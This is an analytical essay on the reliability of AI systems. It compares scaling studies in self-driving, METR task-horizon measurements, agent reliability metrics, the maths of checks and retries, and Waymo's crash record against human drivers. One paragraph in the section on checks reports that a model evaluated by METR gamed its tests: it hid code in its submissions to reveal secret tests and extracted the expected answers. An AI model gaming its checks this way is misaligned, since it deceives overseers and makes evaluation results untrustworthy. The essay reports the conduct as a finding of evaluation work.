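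Careless use of the power law can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, assumed that a car's rate of fatal failures is inversely proportional to its test miles raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. With his illustrative starting values, reaching one death per 100 million miles takes 4 trillion test miles at an exponent of 0.5 and about 10²¹ at 0.3. At Waymo's 271 million miles, even the more optimistic exponent of 0.5 gives 1.2 deaths per million miles, over 100 times the human rate. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have killed hundreds of people by now, and they have not. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, acknowledges that real programmes may learn faster over time.

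### Measured scaling in driving

Several companies have measured how driving models improve with scale. For the largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model received five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users. The input was a simplified description of positions, lanes and traffic lights, so the models mostly did not have to identify these from raw sensor data.

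Prediction error fell as a power of the computing budget, which varied more than a hundredfold. The study's exponents of 0.63 and 0.44 describe how model size and the number of training examples should grow with that budget. With ten times the computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Neither exponent gives the rate at which errors fall, so neither should be used in the formula for nines.

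The error was also starting to level off. A power law plus a constant fitted the results much better than a power law alone, so some error might remain however much computing power Waymo adds. The researchers suspect that the constant comes mainly from the limited data and simplified inputs, but part of it may reflect how unpredictable people are.

These were *open-loop* tests, in which a model predicts what happened in a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives in a simulator and has to continue from wherever its errors put the car. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second simulations and counted a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further, or much less far, than the human driver had. Models with larger computing budgets failed less often. But this count includes harmless differences in pace, and the researchers cautioned that their range of budgets was too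 narrow to establish a power law. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), was more confident, claiming that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and bigger data and models will improve performance.

Results from NVIDIA are less encouraging. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and where the human driver actually took it. This error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, but levelled off towards a floor. On their fitted curve, 512 times as much data reduced the error by about 42%, and unlimited data would reduce it by only about 45%. Improving their best result by 5% would take another 273,000 hours of driving.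 A larger network helped much more, matching the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data.

By this measure, data alone could never provide even 90% reliability. But distance from a human's path is a poor measure of failure, because a car can be a metre from that path and still be safe.

In the closed-loop test, which was closer to what matters, the models drove in a simulator on highways with little traffic, where the main challenge was to stay in lane. The distance they covered before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this plateau partly to situations missing from the training data. People seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

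*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used about 30,000 hours of driving, also found a power law in open-loop tests but not in closed-loop ones, though Baniodeh and colleagues describe the paper as finding one in both. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared models trained to imitate recorded driving with models trained by trial and error in a simulator. Both kinds did better in closed-loop tests with more data, but the imitation models approached a plateau at about 20,000 scenes, and the trial-and-error models had nearly stopped improving by 10,000.

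These are research models, not finished robotaxis, and none of the tests measured serious crashes per mile. But the results suggest that training models just to imitate more hours of ordinary driving soon brings only small gains.

### Tesla's 10 billion miles

Tesla has relied on the quantity of training data more than any other company. In January 2026, its chief executive Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek reported that he had previously indicated that 6 billion would be enough. The post contains no calculation. The 10 billion figure is close to the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for proving a 20% reduction in deaths, but their figure is for testing a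 car rather than training it.

Tesla has since passed the target. Carscoops reported a total of 10.03 billion miles, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, and said that owners still had no unsupervised version. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven just over a million unsupervised miles by early September 2026. That is about one for every 10,000 supervised miles. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla was aiming to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones.

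Waymo runs a large driverless service with less than 3% of Tesla's mileage. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo also uses laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, and operates in a limited area. A camera-based system meant to work almost anywhere may need far more data. Still, Waymo didn't need 10 billion miles for its kind of service, and Tesla has reached that total without delivering the kind it promised its owners.

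What the miles contain also matters. When a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows how to recover from the software's mistake, the kind of example NVIDIA's models lacked, but not whether the mistake would have led to a crash. Waymo argues that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over new situations. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but supervised data does have this limitation.

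### Where failure is cheap to repeat

In software and mathematics, an AI can fail millions of times without hurting anyone. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A coding model can write a program, run the tests and get a result in seconds, and a proof checker can check a formal proof just as quickly. If the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a million attempts provide about 1,000 successes to learn from, and the failures use only computing time.

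Even when failure is harmless, an agent has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Their mistakes did no damage, but agents that press keys more or less at random almost never earn a reward, so they had little to learn from. This resembles the problem Liu and Feng describe, except that the rare event here is success. Developers now begin with a language model, which succeeds often enough for the training to work.

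The task also needs a quick and reliable check, and many forgiving tasks don't have one. Karpathy thought in 2025 that no language model came close to his Korean tutor, who could tell from a short conversation what he knew and always set him work at the right level. A bad lesson does little harm, but a program can't grade it right away, because it takes time to see what the student has learned. Legal advice and budgets have the same problem. Even in software, tests only catch the errors that someone thought to test for, so code with a security hole may pass all of them.

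Driving does surprisingly well by this standard, since a simulator can detect a collision automatically:

| Task | Cost of a failed attempt in training | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that comes with tests | Computing time | Yes, for what the tests cover |
| Formal proof | Computing time | Yes |
| Driving in a simulator | Computing time | Yes for collisions, if the simulator is realistic |
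| Driving on public roads | Possibly a life | Yes for collisions, but too late |
| Tutoring, legal advice, budgets | Usually small | Rarely; it takes an expert or a long wait |

Driving may therefore be easier for an AI to practise than teaching, although it is far more dangerous. The value of that driving practice depends on how much of it carries over to real roads.

### Making rare events less rare

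A simulator used for training doesn't have to match real-world frequencies as closely as one used to estimate a crash rate, because developers can show the network a thousand falling mattresses in a row. Frequencies still matter, though, because Liu and Feng point out that software which overestimates the chance of dangerous behaviour will drive too cautiously.

Waymo found that replaying recordings was not enough, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the car does. In its closed-loop simulations, other vehicles respond if the car brakes or swerves. An automated "critic" checks for bad driving across tens of billions of simulated miles and the millions of real miles Waymo's cars drive each week.

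Simulation's main weakness is in modelling how people behave. A simulated driver who cuts across three lanes has to move as a real one would, but recordings of real drivers doing this are scarce. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling such behaviour open a gap between simulation and reality. Simulation can turn one recorded emergency into thousands of variations, but it is less likely to produce a kind of emergency that nobody has thought of.

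AI can also generate the scenes. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a model that produces varied driving images and improves predictably with scale. Its developers forecast its final performance from models trained with less than a twentieth of the computing. However, a model can get better at predicting typical scenes without generating accidents more realistically. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) instead uses scene prediction to get more out of real recordings. A driver's actions are only a few numbers at each moment, so a network that also learns to predict how the scene will develop gets much more information from the same recording.

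Developers can also choose their real data more carefully. The method in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) learns only from the examples with the largest errors, which made driving safer in rare events but somewhat worse in common ones. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, sorted driving data into categories, estimated how much each would improve the car's compliance with driving rules, and kept adding data from whichever category helped most. Their method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data. Total mileage is therefore a poor measure of how much useful training data a company has.

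Every car also records the traffic around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users and found that the models could also predict the Waymo car's path reasonably well. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstration by Waymo's own drivers. Waymo's sensors recorded all of this data, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

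The remaining option is to reduce the number of dangerous situations. Liu and Feng suggest roadside sensors that warn a car about what it can't see. A company can also keep its cars out of difficult places, which reduces the data it needs but also the number of people it can serve.

### What pretrained models change

Patel objected to using self-driving as a guide to the rest of AI. He said much of the time spent developing driverless cars went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving cars down the road. Models trained on vast amounts of text and images now provide these abilities from the start. If so, putting AI into a new kind of office work should be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

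Karpathy only partly agreed. He accepted that these models bring more general intelligence, and that a special-purpose system may in some ways be harder to build because it isn't a by-product of more general work. But he thought language models were still quite fallible, and did not believe they generalise to new situations "completely out of the box".

Recent driving systems give each of them some support. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash site, which is very close to Patel's example. The model is too slow to control the car and has a poor sense of space, so it supplies only hints, and a faster system does the driving. Waymo does not report how many failures the hints prevent.

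*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA driving model built around a vision-language model. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, that vision-language model scored 66.2% without having been trained on the benchmark, while general-purpose models scored between 46% and 62%. Pretraining therefore provides a good deal of knowledge about roads, but these scores are all far below 90%, or "one nine".

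Pretraining didn't remove the diminishing returns either. When NVIDIA's researchers increased the driving data from 100,000 video segments to 500,000, the model's prediction error fell by 13.4%. Quadrupling that to 2 million segments brought the total reduction to only 14.0%. They used a small version of the model and the same number of training steps each time, so a larger version with more training might have improved more.

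Office work may benefit more from pretraining than driving does. Patel noted, and Karpathy broadly accepted, that a car needs a model small enough to react almost instantly. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models with the same training budget. An AI that writes a report can take several minutes, so it can be the largest model available.

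## Controlled tests of reliability in general-purpose work

Tests of general-purpose work are usually about as lenient as the work itself. The best-known measure of progress is based on the tasks a model completes half the time, but a self-driving car that completed only half its left turns would be useless. Forgiving work may therefore look easy for AI partly because the success rate required in tests is so low. We can check this by keeping the model and the tasks the same and raising the required success rate.

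### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff first find out how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

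chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are very forgiving, since a program can grade them and a failed run wastes only computing time. They are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the grading covers the whole result instead of only what an automatic test can check.

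### One model at two success rates

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the length of the tasks the same model can handle to about a fifth.

The 16-hour estimate is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with this suite because few of the tasks are long enough to show where such a strong model starts to fail. The human timings add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the timings were wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every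 version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task can hurt anyone, so some forgiving work is still hard for AI because the models lack the skill to do it.

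### Ord's half-life

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that a long task may be a chain of small steps in which one failure ruins the whole. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured by a person's working time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would then complete a two-day task only a quarter of the time.

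The horizon at any success rate *p* is then

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

A half-life of 16 hours gives a time horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes at 80% reliability, 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%. Each additional nine in the reliability target divides the horizon by ten.

The measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is well short of the prediction. That alone doesn't refute the model, because a half-life anywhere between 8.5 and 55 hours would predict an 80% horizon between 2.7 and 18 hours. But Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepted another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, in which agents are most likely to fail early in a task and less likely the further they get. The formula gains one exponent, *k*:

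*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (ln(*p*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is the original model. The reanalysis put most AI agents at about 0.6, which makes them better at very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse at short ones. METR's own curve gives a third answer if we draw it through both of the horizons measured for Mythos Preview:

| Assumption (50% horizon of 16 hours) | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
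| Constant chance of failure | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 1.4 min |
| Falling chance of failure, *k* = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds | 1 second |
| METR's curve through both measured horizons | 3 h 6 min (measured) | 4 min | 16 seconds |

The last two columns are extrapolations. No one has measured the 99% horizon, and the three curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% but by a factor of almost 80 at 99.9%. Ord calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain" for this reason, though he thinks much useful work requires that level.

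METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short. The zero-failure formula requires 300 successes in a row to show 99% reliability at a single task length, whereas a whole METR evaluation has only about 1,000 runs spread over every length. Faulty tests would also distort the results, since even a perfect agent scores 99% if one task in a hundred has a broken grader.

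The delay caused by a stricter reliability requirement depends on the same exponent. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If horizons double every four months, the gap between Mythos Preview's two horizons equals about nine months of progress. Each additional nine of reliability beyond 99% would then take another 13 months if the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, or 22 months if *k* is 0.6. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, except that the equal steps here follow from assuming that exponential progress continues.

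### Does real work look the same?

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures roughly test Ord's first model, in which doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Under that model, 46% should fall to 21%, and 23% to 5%. The reported rates are clearly higher in both months, which is consistent with the chance of failure falling during a task.

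Differences in difficulty between tasks could also produce this pattern. Ord had noted that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a half-life predicts, even if each task has a constant chance of failure per minute. The longest tasks that agents complete are then mostly the ones that are easy for their length. OpenAI's tasks differ in this way. Agents working on their own succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve the company's models.

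Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The 50% horizon is below four hours on OpenAI's tasks, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's. The ratio between these horizons means little because both the agents and the tasks differ, but Naam is right that managers can learn little about untidy tasks from a horizon measured on tidy ones. He also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Most forgiving work is untidy, so his evidence is a reason not to assume that such work is generally easy for AI.

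### People fail these tasks too

A 50% success rate is less poor than it sounds, because people who took the same tests also failed often. In the data Ord reproduces, METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. They probably did worse than regular employees would, because they had less background knowledge than people who do the same work in their own jobs.

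If people also fail often, a fixed success rate of 50% or 99% is the wrong target. The AI only has to be about as reliable as people, who fail more often on longer tasks. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* similarly argues that holding the success rate fixed at every task length probably understates how fast AI is approaching human performance in software.

A driver who averages 25 miles per hour and makes mistakes at Patel's rate of one per 400,000 miles has a half-life of about 11,000 hours. METR's testers, treated the same way, had a half-life of an hour and a half. A failed software task isn't much like a crash, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but differing definitions alone can't explain a gap of several thousand times. People are far more reliable at driving than at long programming tasks, so AI has an easier standard to meet in programming,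 whatever the stakes.

### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

A time horizon counts an agent's successes but doesn't show how it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure this separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

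They measured four groups of properties:

| Group | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the outcome, the kinds of action, their order and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, reworded the instructions | How much of its normal accuracy the agent kept in each case |
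| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether 80% confidence meant 80% success, whether successes got higher confidence than failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | Had a language model search the runs for broken rules | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Over 24 months it rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed to repeat it under the same conditions, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones.

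Recent models did improve in other ways: they judge their own chances of success better on average, and they break fewer rules. Most models also coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The published version covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated consistency. Even with these models included, consistency did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

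But the overall score is a questionable guide to whether agents have become more dependable. For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent that always failed a task starts succeeding in four runs out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, even though users would consider this an improvement. Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to separate consistency from accuracy. But a model's score can therefore fall as it learns to do harder tasks, which may explain some of the flat trend.

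The average also rises when an agent takes the same steps in the same order each time, which helps an auditor but matters little to someone who only needs the right answer. It leaves out safety, where progress was clear. There is a good reason for this: an agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks and behaves perfectly in the rest would score 0.99 for safety, and averaging that with other scores would hide the danger. But the headline reliability score therefore excludes the property a safety-critical task needs most.

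Rabanser and colleagues answer a broader objection, that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They argue that this is true only near perfect accuracy, and that below that level two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One might fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a company can identify and give to people, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Their study makes a good case for measuring this difference, but it can't establish how fast reliability is improving across office work because it used only two benchmarks and one agent set-up for each.

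### Five successes out of five

A simpler way to test for dependability is to run each task *k* times and count it only if every attempt succeeds. Researchers write this as pass^*k*. The more lenient pass@*k* counts a task if at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*  and  pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Given five attempts at each task, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets all five right on only 59% of tasks and at least one right on 99.999%, so reporting just the second figure makes it look almost perfect.

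Real failures are not independent, though, because some tasks are harder for an agent than others. METR gives a helpful example. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume that it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the two measures come out very differently from the independent case:

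| 50% success on a single attempt | All five succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 3% | 97% |
| A third always, a third never, a third coin tosses | 34% | 66% |

The pattern METR found is much better for someone who needs the same result every time, but worse for someone who hopes to succeed by retrying, because the agent fails a third of the tasks however often it tries.

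### What retries and checks can repair

Office workers can test an agent's first answer, ask it to try again, or have someone read the result. With these safeguards, even a very unreliable agent can be useful.

Human review is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours and an agent succeeds at it with probability *p*. If reviewing the agent's attempt takes *v* hours and catches every failure, and the person redoes whatever failed, the person's expected time is *v* + (1 − *p*)*T*. The agent therefore saves time whenever *v* is less than *pT*. For a 16-hour task with a 50% success rate, it saves time if review takes less than eight hours. With two hours of review, the job takes ten hours of human time on average instead of 16. A 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable measure for work of this kind.

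Most checks miss something. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time, and an automatic check accepts every right answer but also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. The agent tries again whenever the check rejects its work. On each attempt, 80% of answers are right and accepted, 2% are wrong and accepted, and 18% go back for another try. The share of accepted work that is wrong is

0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02) = 2.4%

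The check cuts the failure rate from 20% to 2.4%, with an average of 1.2 attempts per task. A second check that also misses 10% of failures, independently of the first, would lower the rate to about 0.25%. Each such check adds roughly one nine of reliability and costs far less than training a better model.

The check removes wrong answers, and the retries replace them with right ones. Without a check, retrying doesn't help, because nobody knows which attempt to keep.

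The calculation depends on every attempt being a fresh chance. The results change a good deal if the agent always fails on the same fifth of tasks, as this comparison for a limit of five attempts shows:

| How the failures behave | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and check both err at random | 97.5% | 2.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Agent always fails the same fifth of tasks; check errs at random | 80% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
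| Same fifth; check always misses the same tenth of the wrong answers | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Same fifth; check always misses the same half of them | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, retries do harm because the agent can't do the task. Each retry is only another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check, which happens within five attempts 41% of the time. With no limit on attempts, a wrong answer would eventually be approved for every one of these tasks. The sensible rule is to stop after one or two rejections and give the task to a person.

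We might expect the result in the last row when one language model checks another and the two share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. A second check of the same kind would add almost nothing.

An agent can also exploit the test used to check its work. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored such runs. A program that searches for whatever a test will accept finds the wrong answers that the test misses, so the test's miss rate on ordinary mistakes doesn't predict how often it will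 miss wrong answers from such a program.

People are less likely to share a model's blind spots, but their time is expensive, so it matters whether the agent's confidence is higher for good work than for bad. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable in a job where nobody checks its work before it takes effect.

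## Operating records: driverless cars against human drivers

A driverless car makes its left turns with nobody at the wheel to catch a mistake, so its crash record shows how reliable the software is in a safety-critical task. Among American operators, only Waymo's record allows a full comparison with human drivers. The others must report their crashes too, but they don't publish their driverless mileage, and nobody can work out a crash rate without it. (The federal crash reports cover only American roads, so they can't show how Baidu or WeRide perform in China.)

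### From Google's project to 14 cities

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Renamed Waymo, it first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates the later launches to 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024, on a limited scale, in Austin. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund.)

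The service stayed very small for years. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, lists only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix for 2020, about what five or six Americans drive in a year. By 2024, Phoenix alone accounted for 20.9 million. Waymo's running total was 7.1 million miles in October 2023. It reached 170.7 million in December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million in June 2026. The total has doubled about every six months since October 2023, and over a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

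Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's published ride counts to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. If its cars elsewhere are equally busy, the national figure is around 600,000 a week, up from 400,000 in February.

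### How Waymo builds the comparison

Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report the crashes of their automated vehicles. Until a change in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Because human drivers leave many of their crashes unreported, raw counts would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which are recorded more reliably than dents for both its cars and human drivers. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crowded districts have more crashes, it gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human injury rate by 47%, but it doesn't make this correction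 for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The rates for Waymo and human drivers both measure vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

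The comparison includes crashes that the Waymo car did not cause, but only if it was moving or in traffic and something touched it. If a car swerved and two others hit each other while avoiding it, the crash would not count against the car that swerved, whether Waymo or a human was driving it.

These are the results through June 2026, with the counts worked out from Waymo's published differences:

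| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |

Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at human rates. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The crash count may also rise, because Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as unknown until the report arrives. More than half of the expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the human rate is about four times that of Phoenix. Even if Waymo's estimate of the San Francisco human rate were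 double the true rate, the reduction would still be about 93%.

The injury figure is based on a much larger count, but its weak point is the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo also has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so it can't exclude the others from the human average. If we simply halve the adjusted human rate to allow for them, Waymo's is still about 64% lower.

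### Which crashes disappear

The breakdown by crash type helps address the earlier disagreement over whether safe driving depends on handling rare problems that need real understanding or on avoiding ordinary lapses. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The difference accounts for nearly half of all injury crashes avoided. For single-vehicle crashes, the numbers are 72 and 2.

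Intersections are among the most ordinary problems in city driving, and drivers who run off the road in single-car crashes have often been speeding, drinking or falling asleep. So most of the injuries that Waymo's cars avoid seem to come from human lapses. This supports the commenter who thought a car need only beat typical drivers, at least for injuries on city streets. The evidence is weaker for deaths and for strange situations that Waymo's cars handle by stopping.

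Driverless cars also seem to handle left turns across oncoming traffic well. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the federal reports by crash type and compared the mix with a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the version of the analysis covering almost only Waymo, that share was 9% to 32% of the human share. If Waymo also has about 68% fewer crashes overall, as IIHS estimates, its rate of these crashes is about 90% to 97% below the human rate. This estimate is rough. Jang could not check the model's labels for this crash type directly, and a cruder check without the model confirmed the result under only some weightings of the human data.

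The injury crashes that remain are mostly due to other people's driving. Nearly half of Waymo's, 88 of about 183, are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars run into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers do, but are hit from behind only 40% less often. Better software can do little about a driver behind who isn't looking, so Waymo's injury rate probably can't fall much further while its cars share the road with human drivers. Even if driverless cars cause some rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, as many people suspect, Waymo's cars are still hit from behind less often than human drivers are.

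### What outsiders have found

The IIHS study is the most useful check because it does not rely on Waymo's method. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' written account of every crash they reported from July 2021 to December 2024, and counted only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent than for human drivers. This is almost exactly Waymo's own figure, although IIHS compared Waymo's cars with drivers across each whole urban area and did not give extra weight to crowded districts.

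The results vary by city, however. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both San Francisco results could be right, because the 35% figure includes minor crashes and compares Waymo with human drivers across the wider urban area, including quieter suburbs where people crash less. Still, Waymo is about one and a half times as safe as human drivers in San Francisco by the first comparison and ten times as safe by the second.

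The study is also less independent than it looks, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the accounts that the researchers read. Jang found that in 46% of the cases where the report form named a police agency, the written account left out the police and the language model judged the crash too minor to report. Human readers who see the whole form may do better. But IIHS would have had to overlook about 136 crashes, more than twice as many as it found, to eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

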